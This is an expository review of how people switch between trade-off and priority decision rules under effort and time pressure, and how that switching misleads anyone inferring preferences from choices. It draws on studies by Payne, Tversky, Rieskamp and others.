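# Switching between trade-off and priority rules in choice, and how it misleads inference about preferences

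## Trade-off rules, priority rules and the problem of reading values from choices

Multi-attribute choice is choice between options that differ in several respects, such as flats with different rents and distances from work, job applicants with different levels of intelligence and experience, or medical treatments with different side effects and gains in years of life. Economists and psychologists study these choices both to predict them and to learn what people value. For example, a transport agency that wants to know how much commuters value ten minutes can show them pairs of trips, one faster and one cheaper, and infer the value from their choices. This inference works only if the commuters weighed time against money, and some may have picked the faster trip without considering the price.

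Payne, Bettman and Johnson's *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1986) lists among the major findings of the field that the same person uses different decision rules at different times. Under a compensatory rule (a trade-off rule), a strong value on one attribute can make up for a weak value on another. Under a noncompensatory rule (a priority rule), no strength elsewhere can make up for certain weaknesses. Moving between the two kinds of rule is called strategy switching. It depends in part on task conditions, such as a deadline, the number of options or the price of information, which don't change what the options are worth. The usual explanation is that people save effort when they lose little by doing so.

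Switching between rules makes the task harder for a preference learner, meaning any analyst or algorithm that infers what a person values from their choices. If someone keeps buying the safest product, they may value safety above everything else, or they may have been in a hurry and compared the products only on safety.

### Four rules and two products

Suppose a consumer magazine rates products from 0 to 10 on safety, comfort and price, where a high price rating means a cheap product. A shopper weights these attributes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and is choosing between two products.

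| | Safety | Comfort | Price | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Product A | 7 | 3 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Product B | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6.8 |

Under the weighted additive rule, the shopper multiplies each rating by its weight, adds up the results and chooses the product with the highest total, which is B. B's safety rating is one point lower, which takes half a point off its total, but its higher ratings on comfort and price add two and a half points.

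Under the lexicographic rule, the shopper chooses the product that is best on the most important attribute and looks at the next attribute only to break a tie. The name comes from the dictionary, where the first letter decides the order of two words unless they share it. A scores 7 on safety and B scores 6, so the shopper chooses A without looking at the other two attributes, and would do so even if B scored 10 on both.

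A one-point lead may be too small to mean anything. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) studied a version of the rule that allows for this. The person sets a just-noticeable difference, the largest gap at which two values still count as equal. If the gap on the most important attribute is larger than this threshold, the person chooses on that attribute; if not, they move to the next one. Tversky's example is an employer who cares far more about intelligence than about experience but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. When the scores differ by three points or less, the employer hires the more experienced applicant. In the shopper's case, a threshold of half a point leads to A. With a threshold of one point, 7 and 6 count as a tie, so the shopper chooses on comfort and takes B.

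This sensible-looking rule can produce circular preferences. Suppose three applicants have intelligence scores of 2, 3 and 4 and experience scores of 6, 4 and 2, and the employer ignores intelligence gaps of 1 or less. The first and second applicants differ by only 1 in intelligence, as do the second and third, so experience decides, and the employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third. But the first and third differ by 2, so intelligence decides, and the employer prefers the third to the first. No set of weights can reproduce this pattern, because if the first applicant's weighted total is higher than the second's, and the second's is higher than the third's, the first's must also be higher than the third's.

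Tversky tested for such circles with real bets, which ran from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00, in steps of 1/24 and 25 cents. He showed the chances as sectors on a disc, which made small differences hard to see. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and brought back the eight who showed signs of the pattern for five weekly sessions. Six of the eight chose in a circle, taking the higher payoff between neighbouring bets and the better chance between distant ones. For five of them, the circles were too marked to be random wavering. When he explained transitivity to the participants afterwards, they were almost certain that their own preferences satisfied it. Because he had selected these eight, the experiment shows that some people choose this way but gives little evidence of how many do. A larger, unselected group gives a better idea of how common the pattern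 is. In that group, 13 of 36 students met his screening criterion with these bets, but only 6 did when he widened the gaps between the chances, so the pattern also depends on the options.

In the version of elimination by aspects that Payne and colleagues programmed, the shopper starts with the most important attribute, drops every product that falls below a cutoff on it, and repeats this with the next attribute until one product is left. With a safety cutoff of 7, B is eliminated at once and A wins. With a cutoff of 5 on every attribute, both products pass on safety, but A then fails on comfort, leaving B. According to the *Elimination-By-Aspects Model* entry in Monash University's marketing dictionary, the consumer in Tversky's own version, published in 1972, picks the aspect for each round at random, with a probability proportional to its importance. A shopper with cutoffs of 7 throughout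 would then start with safety half the time and choose A, and start with comfort or price the other half and choose B.

Kohli and Jedidi (2015) stress that elimination by aspects does not assume a consumer who maximises utility. But Hess, Daly and Batley (2018), in *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation*, point to a neglected proof by Tversky that the choices it produces can be reconciled with a random utility model, in which each option has a value plus some random variation and the person takes the option with the highest total. A utility model can therefore describe the choices of someone who never added up the values of an option's attributes.

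The rules also differ in the order in which people read the table, which researchers can observe. Someone who adds up totals tends to finish one product before starting on the next, while someone who follows a lexicographic or elimination rule compares all the products on one attribute first. People also combine rules, for instance by eliminating options until about three remain and then weighing those.

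### Why a shopper might take A

The choice between A and B is a conflict trial because the rules lead to different choices, so what the shopper picks should be informative. If the shopper takes A, at least three quite different explanations are possible.

For a shopper who gives safety lexical priority, no gain in comfort or price outweighs any loss of safety, however small. Lexical priority is easy to confuse with the lexicographic rule because the names are similar and both can lead to the same choices. But lexical priority is a feature of a person's values, while the lexicographic rule is a procedure for making a decision. Many people use the procedure without having the values. Someone who grabs the cheapest washing-up liquid may still think a better one could be worth paying a penny more for.

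Or the shopper weighs every attribute and gives safety a very large weight. With the ratings above, A has the higher weighted total when safety has more than five sixths of the weight. Above ten elevenths, one point of safety outweighs a ten-point lead on both other attributes, so the shopper always chooses the safer product when ratings are whole numbers and differ on safety. This shopper would still give up some safety for a large enough gain on the other attributes, but the rating scale doesn't allow a gain that large. Hess and colleagues describe this as an extremely high sensitivity to one attribute, which only a sufficiently large incentive would overcome.

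Finally, the shopper may be willing to trade safety for comfort at ordinary rates but have taken a shortcut this time, perhaps because there was a queue or there were forty products on the shelf.

Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007), in *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, tried to distinguish these explanations using three surveys of Norwegian travellers. Respondents chose between pairs of trips, and some always took the trip that was best on one attribute, such as the fastest. The trips were based on the respondent's own journey, typically with values 25% above and below the usual level. A commuter with a forty-minute journey and a strong dislike of travelling would thus see times between thirty and fifty minutes, and fares that never fell far enough to make a slower trip worthwhile. Killi and colleagues concluded that the main cause was this combination of a strong preference for one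 attribute and a narrow range of values. Most of the people who always chose by one attribute rated the range they saw on it as "very important", and choosing by travel time alone became more likely with higher income and longer journeys, as one would expect if those people valued time more.

This evidence is decent but indirect. The researchers also asked people which attributes had mattered, but only after the choices, and they admit that people may have been rationalising. They do not rule out shortcuts either.

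Studies that vary the task while leaving people's values alone give better evidence that shortcuts matter. Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025), in *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, randomly assigned Australians to different versions of a survey in which they chose 21 times between two states of health, each described on five attributes such as mobility and pain. In some versions the two states always matched on two of the five attributes, which left less to compare. A statistical model estimated that between 22.3% and 28.4% of people took all five attributes into account without matching, depending on how the researchers had generated the pairs. With matching, the share was between 28.2% and 54.2%. Random assignment should give the groups similar values, so people in the harder versions were, at least in part, ignoring attributes they cared about.

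The percentages deserve some caution because the model assumes that everyone who considers an attribute gives it the same weight. It may therefore classify a person who cares only a little about self-care as someone who ignores it. Jiang and colleagues call for models that can separate these two kinds of people.

Choices that follow a single attribute are common. In the survey reported in *Identifying and analysing dominant preferences in discrete choice experiments*, which covered out-of-hours care by family doctors, 45% of respondents showed this pattern, and the complexity of the choices was one of the factors behind it. According to *Experimental measurement of preferences in health and healthcare using best-worst scaling*, an overview of a method in which people pick the best and worst items from a set, researchers usually cannot tell from the choices alone whether such answers express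 a real preference or a wish to avoid the effort of trading off. If people were avoiding effort, they might have accepted the trade had they paid more attention.

### What a missed shortcut costs

If the shopper has a lexical priority or a very heavy weight on safety, choosing A is evidence of a preference that will still hold next week, but if the shopper took a shortcut, the choice mostly reflects the queue. The task condition is a confound because it pushes choices in the same direction as a strong concern for safety would. A learner who has only seen the shopper in queues has no choices from other conditions to compare.

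Missing this can lead to bad predictions. The learner concludes that safety comes first, but when the queue disappears and the shopper has ten minutes to think, the shopper buys B. More data from the same crowded shop would only have made the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

The other harm comes when the learner acts for the shopper. Suppose a purchasing service has wrongly concluded that the shopper holds a lexical priority for safety. It must choose between a product rated 7 on safety and 0 on everything else, and one rated 6.9 on safety and 10 on everything else. By the shopper's real weights, the totals are 3.5 and 8.45. The service buys the first one, and keeps rejecting trades that the shopper would readily have accepted. Survey researchers face a less obvious form of the problem. Campbell, Hutchinson and Scarpa, in *Lexicographic Preferences in Discrete Choice Experiments*,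 warn that estimates of what people would pay for something are biased if the analyst ignores such rules.

Excluding everyone who seems to use a priority rule does not help much either. Killi and colleagues point out that the analyst loses data, and that if some of those people did care intensely about the attribute, estimates from the remaining sample no longer describe the population. A learner who mistakes a real priority for haste will make trades that the person would find appalling.

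Taking the shortcut does seem to reflect a preference. Killi and colleagues mention people who simplify because they value their time highly, and a shopper who would rather leave the shop than compare comfort ratings has, in a sense, got what they wanted. But that preference is about time, and it gives no reason to think that the shopper would refuse to give up a bit of safety for a bit more comfort if someone else had already done the comparing.

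### Preferences and right answers

Much of the evidence about when people change rules comes from inference tasks, which don't depend on people's values. In these tasks, a person judges which option scores higher on some outside criterion, so there is a correct answer, whereas in preferential choice they pick what they want. *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* (Atun, de Gardelle and Usher, 2026) gives the standard example of judging whether Hamburg or Düsseldorf has more inhabitants. Many people seem to answer from a single cue, such as which city has a team in the top football league. In such tasks, the lexicographic rule is called take-the-best.

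Other experiments are closer to real choices and still have right answers. Atun and colleagues describe a task in which participants pick the better of two job candidates from numerical ratings, using attribute weights that the experimenter sets and shows on the screen, for example 3, 2 and 1. A participant who looks only at the top attribute may be saving effort or making a mistake, but lexical priority cannot be the explanation, because the task does not depend on the participant's own opinion of the attributes. Such tasks are therefore very good for showing that a deadline or a long list changes the rule people use, but they cannot show how often people who put one attribute first in their own shopping do so because of their values.

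In some experiments, the priority comes partly from the participants and partly from the experimenter. In a second study, Tversky asked students which of two college applicants they would admit, after telling them that intellectual ability would naturally matter most.

The two kinds of task may also give different results. Birnbaum (2010) tested whether two changes to a pair of gambles, each too small to reverse a person's preference alone, can reverse it together. Under a strict priority rule they should not, but they did, and most people combined attributes. This does not contradict the 1969 finding that some students' choices formed cycles, but it suggests that those students were a minority, at least for gambles.

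Even when the attribute weights are shown on the screen, choices can mislead researchers about how people decide. Atun and colleagues simulated people who look at one attribute per choice, selected at random but with more important attributes selected more often. A regression on these simulated choices returned nearly the same weights as it did for simulated people who weighed every attribute. The two groups could be distinguished by their accuracy, since with three attributes the one-attribute choosers found the better candidate 73% of the time, compared with 88% for those who weighed every attribute.

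That check is possible only because the task has a better candidate. In preferential choice, researchers have to decide what counts as accurate, and they commonly measure every rule against the weighted total, as Payne and colleagues did in their simulations. This makes sense for a shopper who is willing to trade off safety, because B is then the right choice and choosing A is an error caused by hurrying. But if the shopper holds safety as a lexical priority, A is the right choice and the weighted additive rule gives the wrong answer.

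## Why a person would change rules: effort against accuracy

To test whether people change rules to save effort, researchers need to measure how much work each rule takes and how good the resulting choice is.

### Counting the work

Johnson and Payne (1984), in *Effort and Accuracy in Choice*, broke each rule down into elementary operations, which are small mental steps such as reading a value, comparing two values, adding, multiplying a value by its weight, and eliminating an option. They wrote each rule as a short computer program made of these steps and measured effort by the number of steps. The programs ran as efficiently as possible, keeping only a running total and the best option so far, so the counts are minimum estimates.

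*A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice* (Bettman, Johnson and Payne, 1988) gives conventions for counting operations that also work for products A and B. Under the weighted additive rule, the shopper reads the weight for safety, reads A's safety rating and multiplies the two, then does the same for comfort and price. This takes six reads and three multiplications, and summing the results takes two additions. The shopper repeats these steps for B, then compares the two totals, 4.8 and 6.8. The whole choice takes 12 reads, 6 multiplications, 4 additions and 1 comparison, or 23 operations.

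Under the lexicographic rule, the shopper reads the three weights and makes two comparisons to find that safety matters most. The shopper then chooses by reading and comparing the two safety ratings. This takes 5 reads and 3 comparisons, for a total of 8 operations, or 9 if dropping B counts as an elimination. A third product would add 12 operations under the additive rule but only 2 or 3 under the lexicographic rule.

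### What the shortcut costs in accuracy

Payne and colleagues used these counts in a simulation of ten rules. Besides the rules in the shopper's example, they included one that adds up the ratings without weights, one that takes the first option to pass every cutoff, and one that eliminates some options and then weighs the rest. They ran each rule on 200 random problems in each of 288 conditions. The conditions differed in the number of options and attributes (two, five or eight of each), how unequal the weights were, the cutoffs, and the number of operations allowed. Some sets could also include dominated options, which are worse than another option on every attribute.

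They scored each choice by its relative accuracy:

relative accuracy = (total of the chosen option − average total of a random choice) ÷ (highest total − average total of a random choice)

The totals are weighted, so the additive rule scores 1 when it has time to finish, and random choice scores 0 on average. A random choice between A and B is worth 5.8 on average, so B scores 1 and A scores −1. A rule can do very badly on one problem and still do well across 200.

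The results below are for problems that could include dominated options. The operation counts are averages when there was no limit, and the severe limit is 50 operations.

| Rule | Operations | Similar weights, no limit | Unequal weights, no limit | Similar weights, severe limit | Unequal weights, severe limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive | 160 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Unweighted adding | 85 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
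| Lexicographic | 60 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Elimination by aspects | about 88 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Elimination, then weighing | about 105 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

With unequal weights, the lexicographic rule was 90% as accurate as the additive rule while using a little under 40% of the operations. The weights can be extremely unequal. One problem that the researchers generated in the same way for a later experiment had weights of 0.86, 0.09, 0.03 and 0.02, so attributes other than the top one could matter little. When the weights were similar, such as 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, the lexicographic rule was only 69% as accurate as the additive rule, and adding up the ratings without weights did much better. No shortcut was best for every problem, so a person who wants good choices for little effort has a reason to change rules as the problem changes.

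The limit on operations represented a deadline. With eight options and eight attributes, the additive rule needs about 400 operations, or roughly 50 per option. Under the severe limit, the program using this rule had evaluated about one option when it had to stop, so it chose the best one so far. Elimination by aspects first checks the options on the most important attribute, so it had usually eliminated at least one by then, and it chose at random among the rest.

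Under the severe limit, the additive rule's accuracy fell from 1 to 0.23, averaged over the four combinations of similar or unequal weights, with or without dominated options. In the worst combination it fell to 0.12. The average for elimination by aspects fell only from 0.61 to 0.56. The text of the 1986 paper gives its starting point as 0.69, but that is the average under the mildest limit. In three of the four combinations, elimination by aspects was the most accurate rule under the severe limit or tied for most accurate.

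The simulation shows what a sensible person would do if thinking worked like these programs. It treats every operation as taking the same amount of time, and it assumes that someone in a hurry works at the normal pace until time is up. Real people can also speed up, and Payne and colleagues later tested whether students did.

### Three accounts of how people select a rule

If people do change rules to save effort, the oldest account of how they choose a rule is that they calculate which one is best. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, describes the version that Beach and Mitchell proposed in 1978. In their version, each rule has some probability of leading to the right answer, and more reliable rules tend to take more effort. The person works out the expected benefit of each rule, subtracts the effort it takes and uses the rule with the highest result.

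Rieskamp raises two problems with the effort-accuracy account. It requires a person to put money, accuracy, time and mental strain on one scale, but doesn't explain how. The person also needs a rule for comparing the rules, then a rule for selecting that one, and so on without end. A more practical difficulty is that a full comparison of the rules would usually take longer than weighing the options.

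Rieskamp also reanalysed an experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks that tests whether people think ahead in this way. In 180 trials, 24 participants judged which of two shares would do better. They could buy up to six cues at a penny each and earned 7 pence for a correct answer. Anyone who bought all six could make at most a penny, while guessing earned 3.5 pence on average, so a person who compared costs and benefits beforehand would have bought very little from the start. But in the learning model Rieskamp fitted, the average participant initially leaned slightly towards the weighted additive rule (a probability of 0.59, against 0.41 for take-the-best) and only later learned to use take-the-best, the cheaper rule.

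This is fairly good evidence against careful planning, but the participants did not know at first which cues were best, and they only saw a ranking after 60 trials. Someone who wanted to use take-the-best from the beginning could not have done it properly, so part of what looks like learning which rule to use may be learning which cue to trust. Ten of the 24 participants also leaned towards take-the-best from the start.

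In the second account, people use the rules that have worked before. *SSL* (Rieskamp and Otto, 2006), short for "strategy selection learning", gives each rule a strength that grows whenever the rule earns something. The probability of using a rule is its strength divided by the summed strengths of all the rules. A rule's starting strength depends on the person's initial leaning toward it and on how quickly they learn.

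In Rieskamp's average estimates for the share experiment, take-the-best starts with a strength of about 52 and the weighted additive rule with about 74. If a participant then gets ten answers right with take-the-best, earning 7 pence for each, that rule's strength rises to 122 and the probability of using it rises from 0.41 to 0.62, ignoring the price of cues.

In Rieskamp and Otto's experiments, participants chose repeatedly between investments described by several attributes. According to Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, participants learned within minutes to ignore the other attributes when a single one determined the better investment, and learned to combine attributes when no single attribute did. Rieskamp reports that a learning model gave participants' actual choices an average probability of between 0.74 and 0.79. Kämmer, Gaissmaier and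 Czienskowski (2013), in *The environment matters*, found the same kind of adaptation in 240 people who worked alone or in pairs, in environments that favoured either the weighted additive rule or take-the-best.

This learning is slow to reverse. After a hundred correct answers, take-the-best in the example above would have a strength of about 750. If the environment then changed, the weighted additive rule would need almost a hundred correct answers of its own to catch up, even if take-the-best gained no strength in the meantime. Rieskamp uses this to explain why participants in another experiment adapted slowly to a new environment. For a preference learner, this means a person may be using a priority rule today because of conditions they were in last month. The learning model also depends on feedback about right answers, which a shopper rarely gets. Someone who bought a safe but uncomfortable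 chair, for example, may never find out how the other chair would have felt.

The third account, by Lieder and Griffiths, keeps the weighing of costs and benefits but makes it cheap enough to do. They call it rational metareasoning, which means reasoning sensibly about how much to reason. Rule selection then amounts to picking the rule with the highest value of

V(s, p) = E[U(s, p)] − c × E[T(s, p)]

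Here s is a rule and p is the problem. U(s, p) is the utility of the option the rule leads to, by the person's own values. T(s, p) is how long the rule takes on that problem, and c is the opportunity cost of time, meaning what the person could have gained by spending a second on something else. E is the expected value, used because the person doesn't know the outcome or the exact time in advance.

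A person can estimate a rule's effort and accuracy without running it. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people predict both from visible features of the problem, such as the number of options, using a simple weighted sum that they improve with experience. They estimate that the brain could do this within a fraction of a second, which would avoid an endless regress of deciding how to decide. People also sometimes try a rule whose performance they are unsure of, because otherwise they would never learn whether it works better.

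The second and third accounts differ most when different kinds of problems are mixed. A learner who only knows which rule has worked best on average will use the same rule on easy and hard problems. Lieder and Griffiths (2015), in *When to use which heuristic*, argue that learning models like Rieskamp and Otto's can explain how people adapt when every problem is of the same type, but that people must attend to the features of each problem to switch rules from one decision to the next.

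A 2017 experiment tested whether people match their method to the problem. In it, 100 people recruited online learned two methods of sorting a list of numbers, one faster for short or nearly sorted lists and the other for long lists in nearly reverse order. After 11 training trials, participants said which method they would use on each of 18 new lists, knowing that they would have to carry out one of their choices. They chose the second method for 82% of the long, nearly reversed lists. Learning models that ignore a list's length and order had predicted that people would fail to match the method to the list.

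The result supports the third account, but sorting numbers is very different from choosing a chair. The participants had also just practised both methods step by step, so they knew them better than most shoppers know their own rules.

### How tradeable values lead to priority choices

The formula creates a problem for anyone who infers people's values from their choices. Suppose the shopper, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, often chooses between two products whose ratings are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. Products chosen by the weighted additive rule then have an average total of 6.02, and those chosen by the lexicographic rule average 5.83, a difference of less than a fifth of a point per choice.

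Bettman and colleagues timed trained participants choosing between two options with three attributes. They took 24.6 seconds on average with the weighted additive rule and 12.5 with the lexicographic rule. If the shopper takes as long as they did, the lexicographic rule has the higher value as soon as a minute is worth more than about 0.9 points. A shopper with a train to catch could easily value a minute at more than that, and one with only fifteen seconds could not finish the additive rule.

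Such a shopper would choose on safety every time, even between A and B, where doing so loses two full points. They could not have known this pair was an exception without doing the work that the shortcut avoids. Their choices would look like those of someone with a lexical priority for safety, but if c fell, they would go back to weighing, with the same weights as before.

These choices do carry some information about values. The lexicographic rule works because the person knows which attribute matters most, and it loses less accuracy when that attribute matters much more than the others. In an earlier simulation by Johnson and Payne, a version of elimination by aspects that ignored the importance of attributes had a relative accuracy of only about 0.3. If people select rules sensibly, someone who decides by safety first probably gives safety a large weight.

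### Whether effort can be measured

An analyst cannot observe mental effort. If a shopper chooses on safety alone, the analyst can always claim that weighing was too much work, and if the shopper weighs everything, the analyst can claim that accuracy mattered more. An analyst who can freely choose the operations and c could make the account fit almost any behaviour after the fact.

To help explain why people change rules, Bettman and colleagues measured the effort of using a rule separately from the decision to use it. They trained seven adults to follow six rules exactly, on problems with two to six job candidates and two to four attributes. The information was hidden in cells on a screen, and moving the mouse over a cell opened it only if it was the right one for the rule. The researchers could therefore count the operations for each problem in advance and compare the counts with how long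 people took.

Counts of each type of operation, with a separate duration for each type, explained 84% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for the number of items read. A multiplication took about 2.2 seconds and reading an item about 1.2. Letting these durations differ between rules did not improve the fit significantly, which suggests that a multiplication takes about as much work in one rule as in another. Durations taken from earlier studies of other mental tasks still explained 81% of the variation. This is the most convincing result, because those durations could not have been adjusted to fit this experiment.

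This shows that effort counts can predict how long a rule takes, but not that people choose rules to save that time, because the participants had to use the rules they were given. In a final session they could decide as they liked, and the three who were slower at arithmetic spread their attention less evenly over the information, as people using priority rules do. This only hints that people choose rules to save time, because there were just seven participants.

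Time and felt effort were also only weakly correlated (0.29), and the counts explained 59% of the variation in how effortful participants said the choices were. Some of the appeal of a priority rule may have nothing to do with time or effort. Bettman and colleagues mention that people also want to avoid conflict and to be able to justify what they chose, and "I took the safest one" is an easy justification to give.

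Another worry is that researchers put the familiar rules into their models because they had already seen people use them. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* used a method that works out which rules make the best use of limited thinking in a given choice environment. The method did not start from the known rules, but it arrived at both take-the-best and the weighted additive rule. So there are conditions in which a person who thinks no more than is worthwhile should use a priority rule.

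The value a person puts on time, c, is still hard to estimate because it differs between people and from one afternoon to the next. Estimating it from the same choices it is supposed to explain makes the explanation circular. Experimenters can avoid this by shortening the time available, keeping the options the same, and checking whether people move towards the rules with lower effort counts.

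## What time pressure does to choice rules

If people change rules to save effort, a deadline should push them towards priority rules. But people can also respond to time pressure in other ways, some of which make it look as if they have changed rules when they haven't.

### Four responses to a deadline

A person with less time can read and compare everything as before, but faster. They can weigh only the most important information. They can switch to a simpler rule, such as the lexicographic rule. Or they can keep weighing everything but less carefully, so that their choices contain more error.

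A shopper who works faster still chooses B over A. A shopper who skips price but weighs safety and comfort gets totals of 4.4 for A and 5.4 for B, and also chooses B. But a shopper who only has time to look at safety chooses A, as someone following the lexicographic rule would. A careless shopper usually chooses B and sometimes chooses A by mistake.

Suppose a shopper with plenty of time chooses the safer product in 20% of pairs where it has the lower weighted total, and in 90% of pairs where it has the higher total. The table shows how often the same shopper would choose the safer product in a hurry.

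| Response to the hurry | Safer product has the lower total | Safer product has the higher total |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs everything, only faster | 20% | 90% |
| Makes half the choices on safety alone | 60% | 95% |
| Makes half the choices at random | 35% | 70% |

A preference learner would mistake the choices based on safety alone for a priority for safety, whether the shopper switched rules or ran out of time to read the other information. Random errors can also look like a growing concern for safety if the learner considers only conflict trials, because the share in the first column rises from 20% to 35%. The second column shows that this interpretation is wrong, since someone who had come to care more about safety would not pass up a safer and better product more often.

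### Four gambles in fifteen seconds

Almost all earlier studies of time pressure had compared only the options and the choices. Payne and colleagues also recorded what people read before choosing. In each problem, 16 Duke University undergraduates chose one of four gambles. Each gamble had four outcomes, with payoffs between one cent and $9.99. The four gambles in a problem shared the same four probabilities, so the probabilities worked like attribute weights. The probabilities were similar in ten of the problems and very unequal in the other ten.

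Every student saw each problem twice, once with no time limit and once with a 15-second limit, in random order. As in Bettman and colleagues' timing experiment, students had to move the mouse over boxes to read the information. A program called Mouselab recorded what they read, in what order and for how long. After 15 seconds the boxes stopped opening and the student had to choose. At the end, the researchers picked one problem at random and played the chosen gamble for real money.

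| Measure | No limit | 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | 35.0 | 16.7 |
| Total time looking in boxes | 25.7 s | 8.1 s |
| Time per box | 0.67 s | 0.49 s |
| Share of time on the likeliest outcome | 37% | 40% |
| Unevenness of time across outcomes | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Search index | −0.22 | −0.28 |
| Relative accuracy | 0.62 | 0.48 |

The clearest effect was that students spent about a quarter less time on each box. They also concentrated slightly more on the most likely outcome.

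The search index is the main evidence for a change of rule. It compares the number of moves between boxes within the same gamble with the number of moves between gambles on the same outcome. It is +1 for a person who reads gamble by gamble, as the weighted additive rule suggests, and −1 for a person who reads outcome by outcome, as the lexicographic rule does. The fall from −0.22 to −0.28 means that moves within a gamble went from about 39% to about 36% of the moves counted. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06).

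The rise in unevenness did meet that standard, and Payne and colleagues interpret the two results together as a shift towards priority rules. But a student who always starts with the most likely outcome, and runs out of time before reaching the rest, will also spread their time less evenly without having changed rules. The evidence that students changed rules is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they sped up.

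The shift may have been small partly because few students were using the full weighted additive rule to begin with. That rule needs 16 multiplications for four gambles with four outcomes each. Bettman and colleagues estimated 2.2 seconds per multiplication, so the multiplications alone would take about 35 seconds. Students with no time limit looked in boxes for only 25.7 seconds on average, so many of them had probably simplified the problem already.

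The students searched differently when the probabilities changed. The index was −0.12 when the probabilities were similar and −0.37 when they were very unequal, a difference about four times as large as the effect of the deadline. This fits the simulation results.

The deadline lowered accuracy mainly in the first half of the session. By the second half, students chose about as well with 15 seconds as without a limit. In hurried problems with unequal probabilities, better choices were associated with searching outcome by outcome, but without a limit they were associated with searching gamble by gamble. The simulation had predicted this pattern, which suggests that the students who changed their search in those problems benefited.

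Payne and colleagues then gave ten other students 25 seconds instead of 15. These students opened fewer boxes (23.2, compared with 37.3 without a limit) and spent less time on each (0.56 seconds, compared with 0.65), but the deadline had no detectable effect on the search index or on overall accuracy. The index did change with the probabilities, from 0.12 to −0.13, so the experiment could detect a change in search even with ten people.

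Based on the two experiments, Payne and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure first speed up, then narrow their attention, and change the rule only if that is not enough. If so, choices made under a mild deadline may still reflect ordinary trade-offs. The suggestion is plausible, but it depends on comparing two small groups, one with a change that barely missed significance and one with no change.

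### When being slow costs money

In everyday life, people often hurry because of opportunity costs, such as losing a flat to another tenant while they decide. These costs are harder for a preference learner to detect than a countdown, because purchase records do not show whether the shopper had a train to catch.

Rieskamp and Hoffrage (1999), in *When do people use simple heuristics, and how can we tell?*, asked people to choose under low and high time pressure. They compared two ways of identifying people's rules, by what people looked up and by which rule predicted their choices. They concluded that rules for checking one cue at a time can describe how people decide.

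In *Inferences under time pressure* (2008), the same two researchers tested whether the source of the pressure matters. Participants looked up information on a computerised board before making each inference. In one study, being slow had an opportunity cost, and the lexicographic rule predicted the judgements best. In two more studies, high pressure came from either an opportunity cost or a time limit on each choice. With either source, the lexicographic rule predicted best under high pressure, and a weighted model using all the information predicted best under low pressure.

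This result is better evidence for a change of rule than the small shift in the search index, because the researchers identified the rules from participants' answers. It also comes from inference tasks, so lexical priority cannot explain it. But the rule that predicted answers best may not be the one every participant used, and participants again had to look up information on a board before they could weigh it.

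In *When time is money* (1996), Payne, Bettman and Luce showed by simulation that the lexicographic rule does well when delay is costly. They then ran two experiments that varied whether delay had a cost, how unequal the probabilities were, how closely the outcomes were correlated, and whether the instructions stressed accuracy or saving effort. Participants generally adapted to the cost of delay. But when delay was costly, those told to be accurate had a lower expected payoff than those told to save effort.

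This is probably because people trying to be accurate took too long. If so, the rule a person uses under time pressure also depends on what they think is expected of them. Two people with the same values and deadline may then choose differently because one feels obliged to be thorough.

More recently, Lindig-León, Kaur and Braun (2022) looked for the change in the weights behind people's answers. In *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task*, 16 people sorted panels of abstract symbols into two classes, with limits of one, three or five seconds. Three patterns could appear in a panel. The first appeared in 56% of panels in the first class and 12% in the second. The second appeared equally often in both classes, so it didn't help tell them apart. The third appeared in 62% of panels in the first class and all panels in the second. Participants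 learned these frequencies from feedback.

With five seconds, people used both the first and the third pattern. With one second, they relied mainly on the first and gave the third almost no weight. Lindig-León and colleagues compare this to the take-the-best heuristic.

But people were also close to guessing. They got 64% right with five seconds and 52% with one second, where guessing gives 50% and the best possible score is 80%. Relying on the first pattern alone would have given about 72%, so participants were not just applying a one-pattern rule, but also making many errors or running out of time. The average weight on the first pattern was lower with one second (1.4) than with five (7.4), although it varied so much between people that the size of the drop is not very informative. A learner who looks only at which weight is largest would infer a strong priority in people who were mostly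 guessing.

### When the priority rule is slower

These findings could suggest that hurried people always tend towards priority rules. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017), in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, tested whether such rules are faster to use. They compared take-the-best with tallying, which counts the attributes on which each option is better and picks the option with the higher count. Tallying ignores weights but is still compensatory, because several small advantages can outweigh a large one. Between products A and B, it selects B, which is better on comfort and price.

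Bobadilla-Suarez and Love told each participant which rule to use so they could measure how well people applied it. On every trial, participants saw seven economic statistics for two countries and predicted which country would have the higher economic output. A tick marked the better country on each statistic, a red cross the worse one, and a black equals sign a tie. The order of the statistics changed on every trial, and the two rules always led to different answers. After 72 practice trials with feedback, participants did 72 trials at their own pace and 72 with a two-second limit.

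Among the 179 people analysed, take-the-best was slower than tallying, and the time limit harmed it but barely affected tallying. Take-the-best uses less information, but participants had to remember which statistic was most important, find it in a shuffled list, and move on to the next if there was a tie. Tallying meant counting coloured marks, which was much easier. The analysis probably understates the difficulty of take-the-best, because the researchers excluded people who did poorly in practice or missed too many deadlines. This removed 26 of the 99 people who had to use take-the-best and only 1 of the 107 who had to tally.

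In a second experiment, with 173 people analysed, the researchers listed the statistics in order of importance and replaced the coloured marks with words such as "better" and "worse". The result reversed. Tallying was slower, and the time limit impaired it more. Which rule is faster therefore depends on both how much information the rule uses and how the screen presents it.

A hurried person looking at a comparison chart full of ticks may just count them. A learner who expects time pressure to make people use priority rules would then wrongly conclude that the person cares about every attribute equally.

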